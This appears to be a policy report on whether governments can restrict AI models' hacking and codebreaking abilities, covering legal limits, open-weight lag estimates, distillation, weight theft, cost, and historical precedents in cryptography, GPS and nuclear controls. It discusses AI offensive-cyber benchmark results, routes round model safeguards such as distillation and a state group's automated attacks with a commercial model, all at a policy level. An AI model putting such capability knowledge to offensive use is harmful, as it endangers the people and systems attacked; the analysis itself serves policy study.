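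The NSA's public call in December to abandon vulnerable encryption is evidence against the simplest version of this suspicion. Its foreign targets can follow that advice as easily as Americans can, and an agency that cared only about keeping its access would have stayed quiet. But many targets will take years to switch, and anyone who has recordings of their old messages and an attack on the encryption will be able to read them. The NSA could therefore give the warning and still benefit from the weakness.

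The NSA may also have known about the weakness already. Soghoian considers this the underlying question, and says that only people with access to classified information can answer it. The NSA says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and the public knows little about what they have achieved since the Second World War. If they had found the weakness years ago, the agency would have learned from the AI companies' discovery that others could soon find it too, which would explain both the urgent warning and a request to stop. But the agency might well have done the same if it was learning of the weakness for the first time. The companies could reduce the concern by reporting to NIST and the NSA at the same time and setting a fixed date for telling the people who maintain the affected systems.

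### Can the government forbid the research?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including scientific writing. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", an order that forbids publication instead of punishing it afterward. The government tried to restrain technical information in two older cases, though neither produced a final ruling from a higher court.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government told him he would need an arms-export licence to publish it, and in 1995 he sued (*Bernstein v. Department of Justice*). A federal district court held that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999, but the full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case. The government then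 relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a new ruling from the appeals court. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that the district court's decision is therefore not binding on other courts.

In *United States v. Progressive*, the government won a court order in March 1979 that temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although the article's author had no access to classified documents. The judge feared that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information, so an appeals court never decided whether the judge had been right. The magazine then published the article.

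In the *Progressive* case, the government could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody creates it, even outside the government. No similar law covers mathematics that could break encryption, and officials generally can't classify a company's own research unless the government has some ownership or control of it. Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous AI, conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation. They also think secrecy rules for AI research would survive in court only if the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The government's own statement that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" would make this harder to show, though officials could reply that publishing the details would create one.

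Neither case settles whether the government can stop research before there is anything to publish. Bernstein had already written his program and the magazine had its article, whereas a pause prevents a company from running a model on a mathematical problem at all. A court might treat this as a restriction on scientific inquiry, which deserves strong protection, or on operating a machine, which the government can regulate more easily. Mark and Scher expect academic research to receive stronger protection than commercial research, so research at an AI company might be less protected.

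The legal status of the models is also uncertain. The judges who sided with Bernstein in 1999 emphasised source code, which programmers read and use to explain ideas to one another. People can't read a model's weights in that way. Mark and Scher therefore think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people produce with its help, but probably not its weights. On that view, the government could more easily restrict the release of a model that is good at codebreaking than forbid a mathematician to publish an attack found with it.

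Security clearances would let the government avoid part of this problem. People who receive one sign an agreement to keep secrets, and in 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who published a book without the agency's approval. A researcher who signed would have a much weaker free-speech claim than one who had not. But if the government made a clearance compulsory for private research, the researcher could argue that the agreement was not voluntary.

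An informal government request is the hardest kind of limit to challenge in court. A company may stop its own research for any reason and may refuse to let customers use its model to study encryption. A court would have to find that officials had coerced the company before it could treat the pause as the government's act. Companies willing to cooperate have little reason to sue, and an outside cryptographer would first have to show that the request had harmed him.

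## How restricted capabilities spread

Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used encryption within a few months. Restricting one company's model or research works only until someone else gets the same capability another way. Rivals can develop it themselves, download a model that has it, train on the restricted model's answers, or steal the model itself. Training also gets cheaper, and a skilled person with good tools may manage with a weaker model. Each restriction slows only some of these routes.

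### Rivals at the same stage

A rival can develop the same capability without access to the restricted model. The leading laboratories use similar chips, data and methods, so they often reach similar abilities at about the same time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives hacking scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with the filters around them switched off. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, against 65.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored higher at building exploits, with 57.2% to GPT-5.5's 40.7%. Anthropic's partners therefore had an exclusive lead in building exploits but not in solving the puzzles. OpenAI's safeguards still limited what the public could do with GPT-5.5, but OpenAI chose those limits independently of Anthropic's list of partners.

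Approved-user lists and export controls on a model don't stop a rival from building its own model, though limits on advanced chips can slow the rival down. A research pause affects only the laboratories that agree to it, and the three American companies that reportedly paused their codebreaking work have competitors in China.

### Models anyone can download

A rival that keeps its model closed adds only one company to those with the capability, but publishing the weights gives the capability to everyone with suitable hardware, including people who could never have trained such a model.

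The White House's testing framework leaves out open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp and colleagues. Washington also considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A ban would have had a limited effect, because people could still have downloaded a stronger Chinese model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Beijing has more influence than Washington over access to Chinese models, because its draft export controls could delay some releases.

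### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag is to take a new one, find the closed model that first matched its test scores, and count the time between their releases. The results vary a great deal, even for a single model. These are five estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026:

| Basis of the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek chose and reported | About 2 months |
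| A general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | About 8 months |

The index figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the two hacking figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI explains much of the difference between its own result and DeepSeek's by the choice of tests. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, and V4 Pro did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported, including hacking puzzles and a private programming test. A developer can train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found the same pattern, with open models lagging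 by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

A lag of several months can mean a large difference in ability. To combine results from different tests, CAISI gives each model a skill level, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. On the scale CAISI publishes, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and V4 Pro at 800, so on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

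The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one scored higher by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. Epoch thinks both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

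Raschka's estimates show how much the lag of open-weight models depends on the date of comparison. He used a general index and compared these models only with publicly available closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

Estimates of the lag in hacking are mostly longer than Raschka's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch's October result for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The table lists these figures alongside three results for GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and a December result from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

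| Open-weight model | What the test covered | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, June | General ability | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June | Hacking | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | General ability | 64 days at release | Raschka |
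| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | Simulated network attacks | About 5 months | AISI |
| Amazon Ergo, December | General ability | 175 days at release | Raschka |

For an agency worried about hacking, the most useful range for the lag is four to seven months. That is shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025, but its December results suggest that the lag has since held roughly steady. Defenders may still be less safe than before, because both the leading models and those behind them have become much better at hacking.

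### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before releasing it. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model lost only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The likely reason is that attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, which is why Casper and colleagues doubted this method for hacking. A model that is very good at writing and repairing software has learned most of what it needs to attack it.

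Moonshot's precaution also did not include effective refusals. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the model refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, and that AISI did not have to modify or trick it. Moonshot could have removed more, which would have made the model somewhat worse at ordinary programming, but an open-weight developer competing for programmers has little commercial reason to do that.

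### Can open models do what Mythos did?

Mythos became known for finding software flaws that experts had missed for decades. To test convincingly whether an open-weight model can do the same, researchers would need to give it the complete, unpatched software without saying where the flaws were, then count the flaws it found and its false alarms, and record the cost. Each published comparison covers only part of this.

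In June, during the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic reported that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. By Anthropic's account, those flaws were minor and already known, so the result is weak evidence that Kimi K2.7 could have found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, tested GLM-5.2 on investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as leading American models. These tests measure the ability to discover vulnerabilities more directly, but they do not establish that GLM-5.2 would find the same flaws as Mythos in a large, unfamiliar program.

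Open-weight models did much worse at turning a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. It gives the model a vulnerable copy and the patch that fixes it, so the model doesn't have to find the flaw. In CAISI's July assessment, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%.

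Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3 at 32%. Kimi K3 made partial progress on many of the 41 flaws but never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The best closed models reached it for 20 flaws on average. The security company Irregular describes a similar limit in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but Irregular could not verify any solution on its hardest set of problems.

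By December the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5, at least in simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI tested both models on three "cyber ranges", simulated company networks where a model must plan and carry out a multi-step attack against basic defences such as live antivirus software. On one range, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. Kimi K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, and neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy.

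*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot therefore did not need to train a new model from scratch to make this progress. An official who looked only at the July results might have expected the lead in serious hacking to last longer than it did. But a cyber range does not test whether a model can find a decades-old flaw in code that is new to it, so it remains unproven that Kimi K3.1 Pro could have replaced Mythos in Anthropic's partner programme.

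Closed models have also improved. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest range, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never solved it. Zero Energy has stronger security than the earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. At the measured lag, an open-weight model might match this result in the first half of 2027, though the lag after one jump in capability doesn't reliably predict the lag after the next.

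### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation lets a rival train its own model on a stronger model's answers and so skip some of the expensive trial and error that the original developer went through. The rival still needs a good model to start from and chips to train it on.

Distillation copies only what appears in a model's outputs. If a service refuses to write exploits for the public, a rival cannot collect many examples of them. Vetted access therefore has a second purpose, because it also keeps a function from rivals posing as ordinary users. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on exploits compared with its other results. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but Moonshot may also have spent less effort on exploits.

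Public evidence about particular models is thin. Axios reports that Graphistry's researchers suspected GLM-5.2 of being an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for less than eight weeks when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so Z.ai would have had to collect GPT-5.5's answers and train on them quickly, which is possible for a late stage of training. Similar behaviour alone cannot prove distillation, since the models may have learned from the same public text. American laboratories complain of distillation often enough that it is probably happening on some scale, but it is unknown how many months it takes off the lag.

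Developers can make this route harder by checking identities, limiting how many questions a customer sends and looking for groups of accounts that work together. Memorandum 11 directs American agencies to help companies counter it. A ban on foreign users would make it harder still, but a determined laboratory could buy access through a company in a permitted country. Developers can detect large-scale copying more easily than a few thousand well-chosen questions.

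### Stolen weights, borrowed ideas and published fixes

Stealing a model's weights is the fastest and most exact way to spread its capabilities. It is also the route that security measures address most directly, through locked-down data centres, staff vetting and the NSA's partnerships with AI companies. No case had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but this is only modest reassurance because a competent intelligence service would try to keep a theft secret.

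Ideas are harder to contain because researchers change jobs, publish papers and talk to one another, and most of this is legal. A researcher may need only an hour to explain a training method that a laboratory spent a year finding. Secrecy agreements and security clearances slow this exchange within one country's companies, but they also slow the companies' own research.

Fixes for flaws that a restricted model finds can reveal those flaws to others. When a software maker publishes the code for a fix, a reader can compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A defender with exclusive use of the best model could therefore find and fix a flaw, and an attacker with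 a weaker model could learn about it from the fix. Restricting the stronger model doesn't prevent this, but delivering updates faster gives attackers less time to exploit what they learn.

### Cheaper training

The cost of training a model to a given level falls as chips improve and developers find more efficient methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of this. The access effect is that more developers can afford a capability that only the leaders had before. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leaders, can get a better model for the same money.

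Suppose that a certain level of hacking ability costs $400 million to train and that the cost halves every year. After two years it costs $100 million, and many more companies and governments can afford it. But a leader that still spends $400 million can then train a model that would have cost $1.6 billion two years earlier, so it gains a new capability as others acquire the old one.

How much a lead in AI capability helps depends on the target. An agency that spies on a well-defended ministry needs to be ahead of the ministry's defenders, so it benefits from keeping its lead even as older capabilities spread. But older capabilities are enough to harm a waterworks with outdated control software, and more people have them each year. Better models elsewhere don't protect the waterworks unless its operators use them or get help from someone who does.

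Running a capable model also gets cheaper. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models' performance within a year. It used general tests, and hacking ability has jumped since, in 2026, so the finding may not hold for Mythos-level hacking. If it did, home computers would be running models with that ability some time in 2027.

Restricting who may use a model doesn't slow the fall in costs. Chip controls can raise the price a particular country pays, and laboratories can keep their efficient methods secret, but neither reverses the trend. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. A government can therefore reasonably hope to stay ahead, but not to keep a particular ability scarce permanently.

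### Good tools and skilled users

A model is rarely used on its own, and the software around it and a skilled user can together get much more from it than its test score indicates. The software, often called a harness or scaffold, can divide a job into steps, let the model run programs, keep notes and check the results. The user can direct the model to the right part of a system and discard its bad ideas.

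In the best-known case, which Anthropic reported and RUSI cites, a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. The group used a model that Anthropic sold commercially, with software it had built around the model. Restricting only the strongest model would not have stopped the group, but Anthropic could still detect it and close its accounts. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation understates the danger. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that benefits from demand for cyber defence, but AISI similarly says its own tests probably slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not try to get the best out of them.

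Repeated attempts can also make up for a model's unreliability. In July, Kimi K3 completed one of AISI's older ranges, a 32-step attack on a small and poorly defended network, in one of ten attempts. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. An unreliable model is then nearly as useful as a reliable one if failures do the attacker little harm. On a real network they might do a lot, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. AISI's range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

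Governments have few ways to restrict harnesses, because harnesses are ordinary software that companies use for ordinary work. Better basic security, such as two-factor authentication and up-to-date software, helps more because an attacker then needs more than patience and a mediocre model.

### A toy model of delay

Simple arithmetic shows why closing one route usually delays a rival less than one might expect. Suppose a company restricts a new capability that a rival could get through distillation in 12 months on average, independent development in 18 or theft in 24. These numbers are invented. The calculation assumes that each route's monthly chance of success stays the same however long the rival has been trying, and that the routes don't affect one another.

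Under those assumptions, the monthly rates can be added. The average wait until the first route succeeds is 1 / (1/12 + 1/18 + 1/24), or about 5.5 months, less than half the 12-month average for the fastest route alone. If *T* is the average wait until the first success, the chance that the rival still lacks the capability after *t* months is e^(−*t*/*T*).

| Case | Average wait | Chance the rival has nothing after 6 months |
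|---|---|---|
| All three routes open | 5.5 months | 34% |
| Theft blocked | 7.2 months | 43% |
| Distillation blocked | 10.3 months | 56% |
| Distillation blocked, and the other two rates rise by half | 6.9 months | 42% |
| All three rates halved | 11.1 months | 58% |

In the model, blocking distillation completely adds 4.7 months to the starting lag of 5.5 months, though no government could be sure of blocking it completely. The starting figure is close to the measured lag in hacking, but this is not evidence for the model, because many other combinations of routes would give the same total.

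Holding back a release for 30 days, the longest period of early government access under the executive order, delays a rival from gaining the capability by at most 30 days, and only if every route to it has to wait for the release. A rival's own research continues during the hold, and an attempt at theft might too. If the hold delays only distillation, the rival gains the capability about 13 days later on average.

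The assumption of constant rates suits theft better than development. A thief might succeed in any month, but a laboratory that has just started a training run has almost no chance of finishing it the next day. If the three routes took exactly 12, 18 and 24 months, the first success would come after 12 months, and blocking distillation would delay it to 18. The constant-rate model therefore probably overstates the chance of early success.

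Blocking one route can also increase the use of others. RUSI expects restrictions on American models to push other countries towards open-weight and home-grown ones. A laboratory that can no longer copy an American model might put more people and chips into its own research. In the table, if blocking distillation makes the other two rates rise by half, the gain shrinks from 4.7 months to 1.3. If the rival succeeds by any route and publishes its weights, other countries and criminals get the capability at the same time, however well the remaining routes were guarded.

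Links between routes can also help a government when the routes depend on the same scarce resource. A shortage of chips would slow a rival's own training and its distillation, and make stolen weights harder to use. If the shortage halved all three rates, the average wait would double to 11.1 months, slightly longer than if the government blocked the fastest route completely.

### When controls could last longer

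The best argument for long-lasting controls therefore concerns chips, because a laboratory can quickly copy a method but not a data centre. Export controls on chips are also easier to enforce than controls on ideas, because chips are physical objects that only a few companies make. The November rule on remote access makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent abroad the chips they can't import.

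Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the leaders despite export controls on chips. Supporters of the controls can argue that without them the lag would have been shorter, or Chinese models would have been ahead, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The controls may have more effect as leading models come to need more computing power, though more efficient methods reduce that effect.

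Securing the weights adds to this because copying them is the only way to get the exact capability immediately. If a developer guarded its weights well, kept its most dangerous functions for vetted users and shared few of its methods, rivals would have to develop the capabilities themselves, which is slow for anyone short of chips. RUSI noted in June that closed models were still better at the hardest reasoning about exploits, and the July results on ExploitBench supported this. AISI's Zero Energy results suggest that the leading developers still have abilities of this kind to protect.

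Some capabilities may also require so much computing power that having the weights is not enough to use them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 3 terabytes, which would require 22 of Nvidia's H200 chips just to store them in memory. Compressing them to half a byte each would still require 11. A student couldn't run the model at home, but a criminal group could rent the machines and a government could buy them.

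Cost is a weak barrier to attacking a single target. Martin reported that AISI put the cost of each successful attack on its simulated networks at about $42 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In AISI's July tests of older models, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far.

A million runs at $46 each would cost $46 million, so perhaps only big companies and states could afford to search a large part of the world's software. Codebreaking could require even more computing power, since the AI companies told officials they could plausibly break encryption if they had enough of it. Even if the weights were public, a government could keep most groups from using capabilities like these for years by limiting large supplies of chips or requiring cloud companies to know who is renting them.

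The cost of computing limits who can search for exploits and mathematical attacks more than it limits who can use them once they are found. A completed exploit, or a mathematical attack that needs little computing power to use, can run on an ordinary computer. A government that relied on the cost of computing would therefore also have to keep the results of other people's searches from spreading.

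## How long earlier restrictions on sensitive technology lasted

Most limits on AI models date from 2026, so nobody yet knows how long they will last. Governments have restricted other technologies for much longer, and in several cases declassified papers show when insiders had a capability and when outsiders got it. The gap between those dates measures the delay better than how long the secrecy or the rule lasted, because a restriction can stay in place long after it stops working.

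### Public-key encryption in Britain

In the 1960s, armed forces struggled to manage the huge numbers of secret keys their communications required. James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, wondered whether two people could communicate securely without sharing a key first. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that the question came to him in bed one night and that he proved in a few minutes that this was possible in theory. He reported the proof in January 1970 but did not know enough number theory to find a practical method.

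His colleague Clifford Cocks found one and described it in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). The recipient multiplies two large primes and sends the product, *N*, to the sender. The sender raises the message to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends back the remainder. Only someone who knows the two primes can easily recover the message.

American researchers arrived at the same ideas independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford presented the general concept in June 1976, and three researchers at MIT described RSA, which is almost identical to Cocks's method, in April 1977. The general concept had therefore stayed secret for about six years and five months, and Cocks's method for about three years and four months.

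GCHQ seems to have made little use of its lead. In December 1977, Ellis wrote that the technique was only then "being considered for possible applications", according to a document quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history written for the NSA, describes a classified paper from July 1976 in which Ellis thought Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work, but they had a working method a month later.

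GCHQ did not reveal until December 1997 that it had invented public-key cryptography first. For the last 20 years of that secrecy, anyone could read about the method in a library, and the secrecy protected the fact that GCHQ had been first. When Whitfield Diffie, who had co-published the idea in 1976, asked GCHQ's James Ellis in a pub in 1982 how he had invented it, Ellis replied, "that is what you did".

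### An attack that IBM kept quiet

IBM and the NSA kept a different discovery secret for much longer. An IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and banks used widely. Coppersmith, a member of the team, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew by 1974 of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis.

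The attacker has the target machine encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. The machine mixes the same bits of the secret key into both, so those bits cancel out when the attacker compares the two results. In symbols, (*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*, where *k* is part of the key and ⊕ marks the positions where two strings of bits differ. Some differences between messages lead to particular differences in the output more often than by chance. With enough pairs, the attacker can work out the key.

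Coppersmith said 20 years after the events that IBM, after talking to the NSA, withheld differential cryptanalysis because publishing it would have reduced the American lead in cryptography. He said the team meanwhile designed DES to resist the technique. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) described an attack that could break a version of DES with eight rounds of scrambling in a few minutes on a personal computer. The actual standard has 16 rounds, and the attack was faster than trying every key only for versions with up to 15. Biham and Shamir later extended it to all 16, but the extended attack was impractical because it needed more than 100 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing. DES's resistance to the technique supports Coppersmith's account.

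The attack stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years, and then several researchers found it at almost the same time. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against a Japanese cipher. In 1989 Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before Biham and Shamir's papers. Coppersmith does not say that Shamir's demonstration prompted Murphy, who may have been building on den Boer's work. But announcing an attack could prompt others to look for the method, and Anthropic and OpenAI took a similar risk in December 2026 when they announced weaknesses in encryption and withheld the methods.

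### Reviewing papers and sealing patents

The NSA also tried to limit what outsiders published. In July 1977 an engineering society received a letter warning that talks planned for a symposium might break arms export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA, according to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead that October, and the government took no action. Hellman presented his students' work there because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor could better withstand prosecution.

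The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the agency a stronger tool. If the head of an interested agency decides that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must order secrecy and withhold the patent, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The statute, published by GovInfo, limits each order to a year but lets the office renew it repeatedly.

In spring 1978 George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how the device worked. After protests, the government lifted the order in June, about two months later. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, admitted that the material had already appeared in print.

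Other secrecy orders have lasted for decades. The House Committee on Government Operations reported in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that the NSA had seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old. Across all agencies, 6,471 orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The patent office lifted only 40 that year. But the age of an order is poor evidence of how long a capability stayed scarce, because an order applies only to an invention for which somebody has sought a patent and cannot stop another person from having the same idea.

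Inman wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration did. An internal NSA history called his bill "dead on arrival", according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). Inman settled for a voluntary scheme in which authors sent papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, both of which it resolved with the authors. The scheme lasted about a decade and does not seem to have held back much research. The NSA reportedly wants a "first look" at AI companies' codebreaking results, which could be stricter than Inman's scheme if the companies have to wait for the agency's approval.

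The NSA had more success with technical standards. It wanted IBM to shorten the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key took 1/256 as much work as trying every 64-bit key. The agency could weaken widely used encryption this way without stopping anyone from publishing a paper.

### Encryption for export

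US export law treated encryption as a weapon. Americans could use strong encryption at home, but companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. The knowledge was already public, and MIT received 7,000 requests for its report on RSA. The government was therefore restricting products that foreigners could build themselves with some effort.

The U.S. government relaxed its rules on encryption exports in stages during the 1990s. It eased the terms for banks and for products with "key recovery", which allows someone other than the user to obtain the key. In 1998 it eased the limits on 56-bit encryption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to businesses and individuals. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce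 Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) explained that companies could also sell ordinary retail products to foreign governments. By then, almost 23 years had passed since the publication of the RSA encryption method.

Foreign developers were already meeting some of the demand for encryption that American companies had difficulty exporting. Computerwoche cites BestCrypt, a Finnish product, and reports that the American company Sun Microsystems announced it would sell encryption software from a Moscow firm. Under the rules, Sun could sell Russian encryption abroad more easily than it could export its own.

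Inman later said that people took up encryption much more slowly than he had feared, so foreigners encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had projected. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he recalled. If he is right, the export rules explain only part of the delay. The rules became much harder to defend in the 1990s, when online businesses needed encryption and a court had ruled against the licensing of source code.

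### The blurred GPS signal

A GPS receiver calculates its distance from a satellite by timing the satellite's signal. The signal travels 100 metres in a third of a microsecond, so even a tiny clock error matters. Until 2000, the US military deliberately made the clocks slightly wrong and altered the data about the satellites' positions, as Leick describes in *SA Discontinued*. Military receivers could remove these errors. Civilians could find their position only to within about 100 metres, compared with 10 metres or better afterward, Lopez reported.

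The military began this practice, called Selective Availability, in 1990. It soon had to suspend the practice because American forces in the Gulf War were short of military receivers and were using civilian ones. Civilians also found a way around it. Two receivers near each other get almost the same error, so a station at a known location can measure the error and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard ran such stations itself.

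President Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS accuracy, on 1 May 2000, after about ten years. According to DCSki, the government had planned to end it by 2006, once it could block GPS in a single region during a conflict, but successful tests allowed it to stop early. The military developed this narrower restriction, which left most civilians unaffected, while the old one was still in place. In 2007 the government decided to buy new satellites without the feature, according to its official page on *Selective Availability*.

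### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested one in August 1949. American secrecy therefore delayed the country's most capable rival by about four years. Nuclear controls have kept most other countries from getting the bomb for far longer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have it by 1975. As of 2026, nine countries are known or believed to have it.

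Secrecy about the design does not explain this. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. By 1967 they had a design that experts thought would work. They did not have to obtain the fissile material, which is the hardest part of making a bomb.

Less than 1% of natural uranium is the type needed for a bomb, and a country has to separate it from the rest in a large plant, usually with thousands of centrifuges. A bomb can also be made from plutonium, but that requires a reactor and a chemical plant to process the reactor's fuel. These facilities take years to build and are hard to hide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors keep track of their nuclear material. The United States and the Soviet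 Union both supported the treaty because neither wanted more nuclear powers.

The controls have had serious failures. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Libya never managed to build a working enrichment plant, even though it had drawings, parts and a government willing to pay.

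### The delays side by side

| What was restricted | Who restricted it | How others got it or the limit ended | How long it held | What the time was used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ | Stanford researchers had the same idea | 6 years 5 months, 1970–1976 | Finding a practical method |
| Cocks's method | GCHQ | MIT researchers reinvented it | 3 years 4 months, 1973–1977 | Little, as far as is known |
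| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | Academic researchers rediscovered it | About 16 years, 1974–1990 | Strengthening DES |
| Davida's encryption device | Patent office, for the NSA | The government withdrew the order after protests | About 2 months, 1978 | Nothing known |
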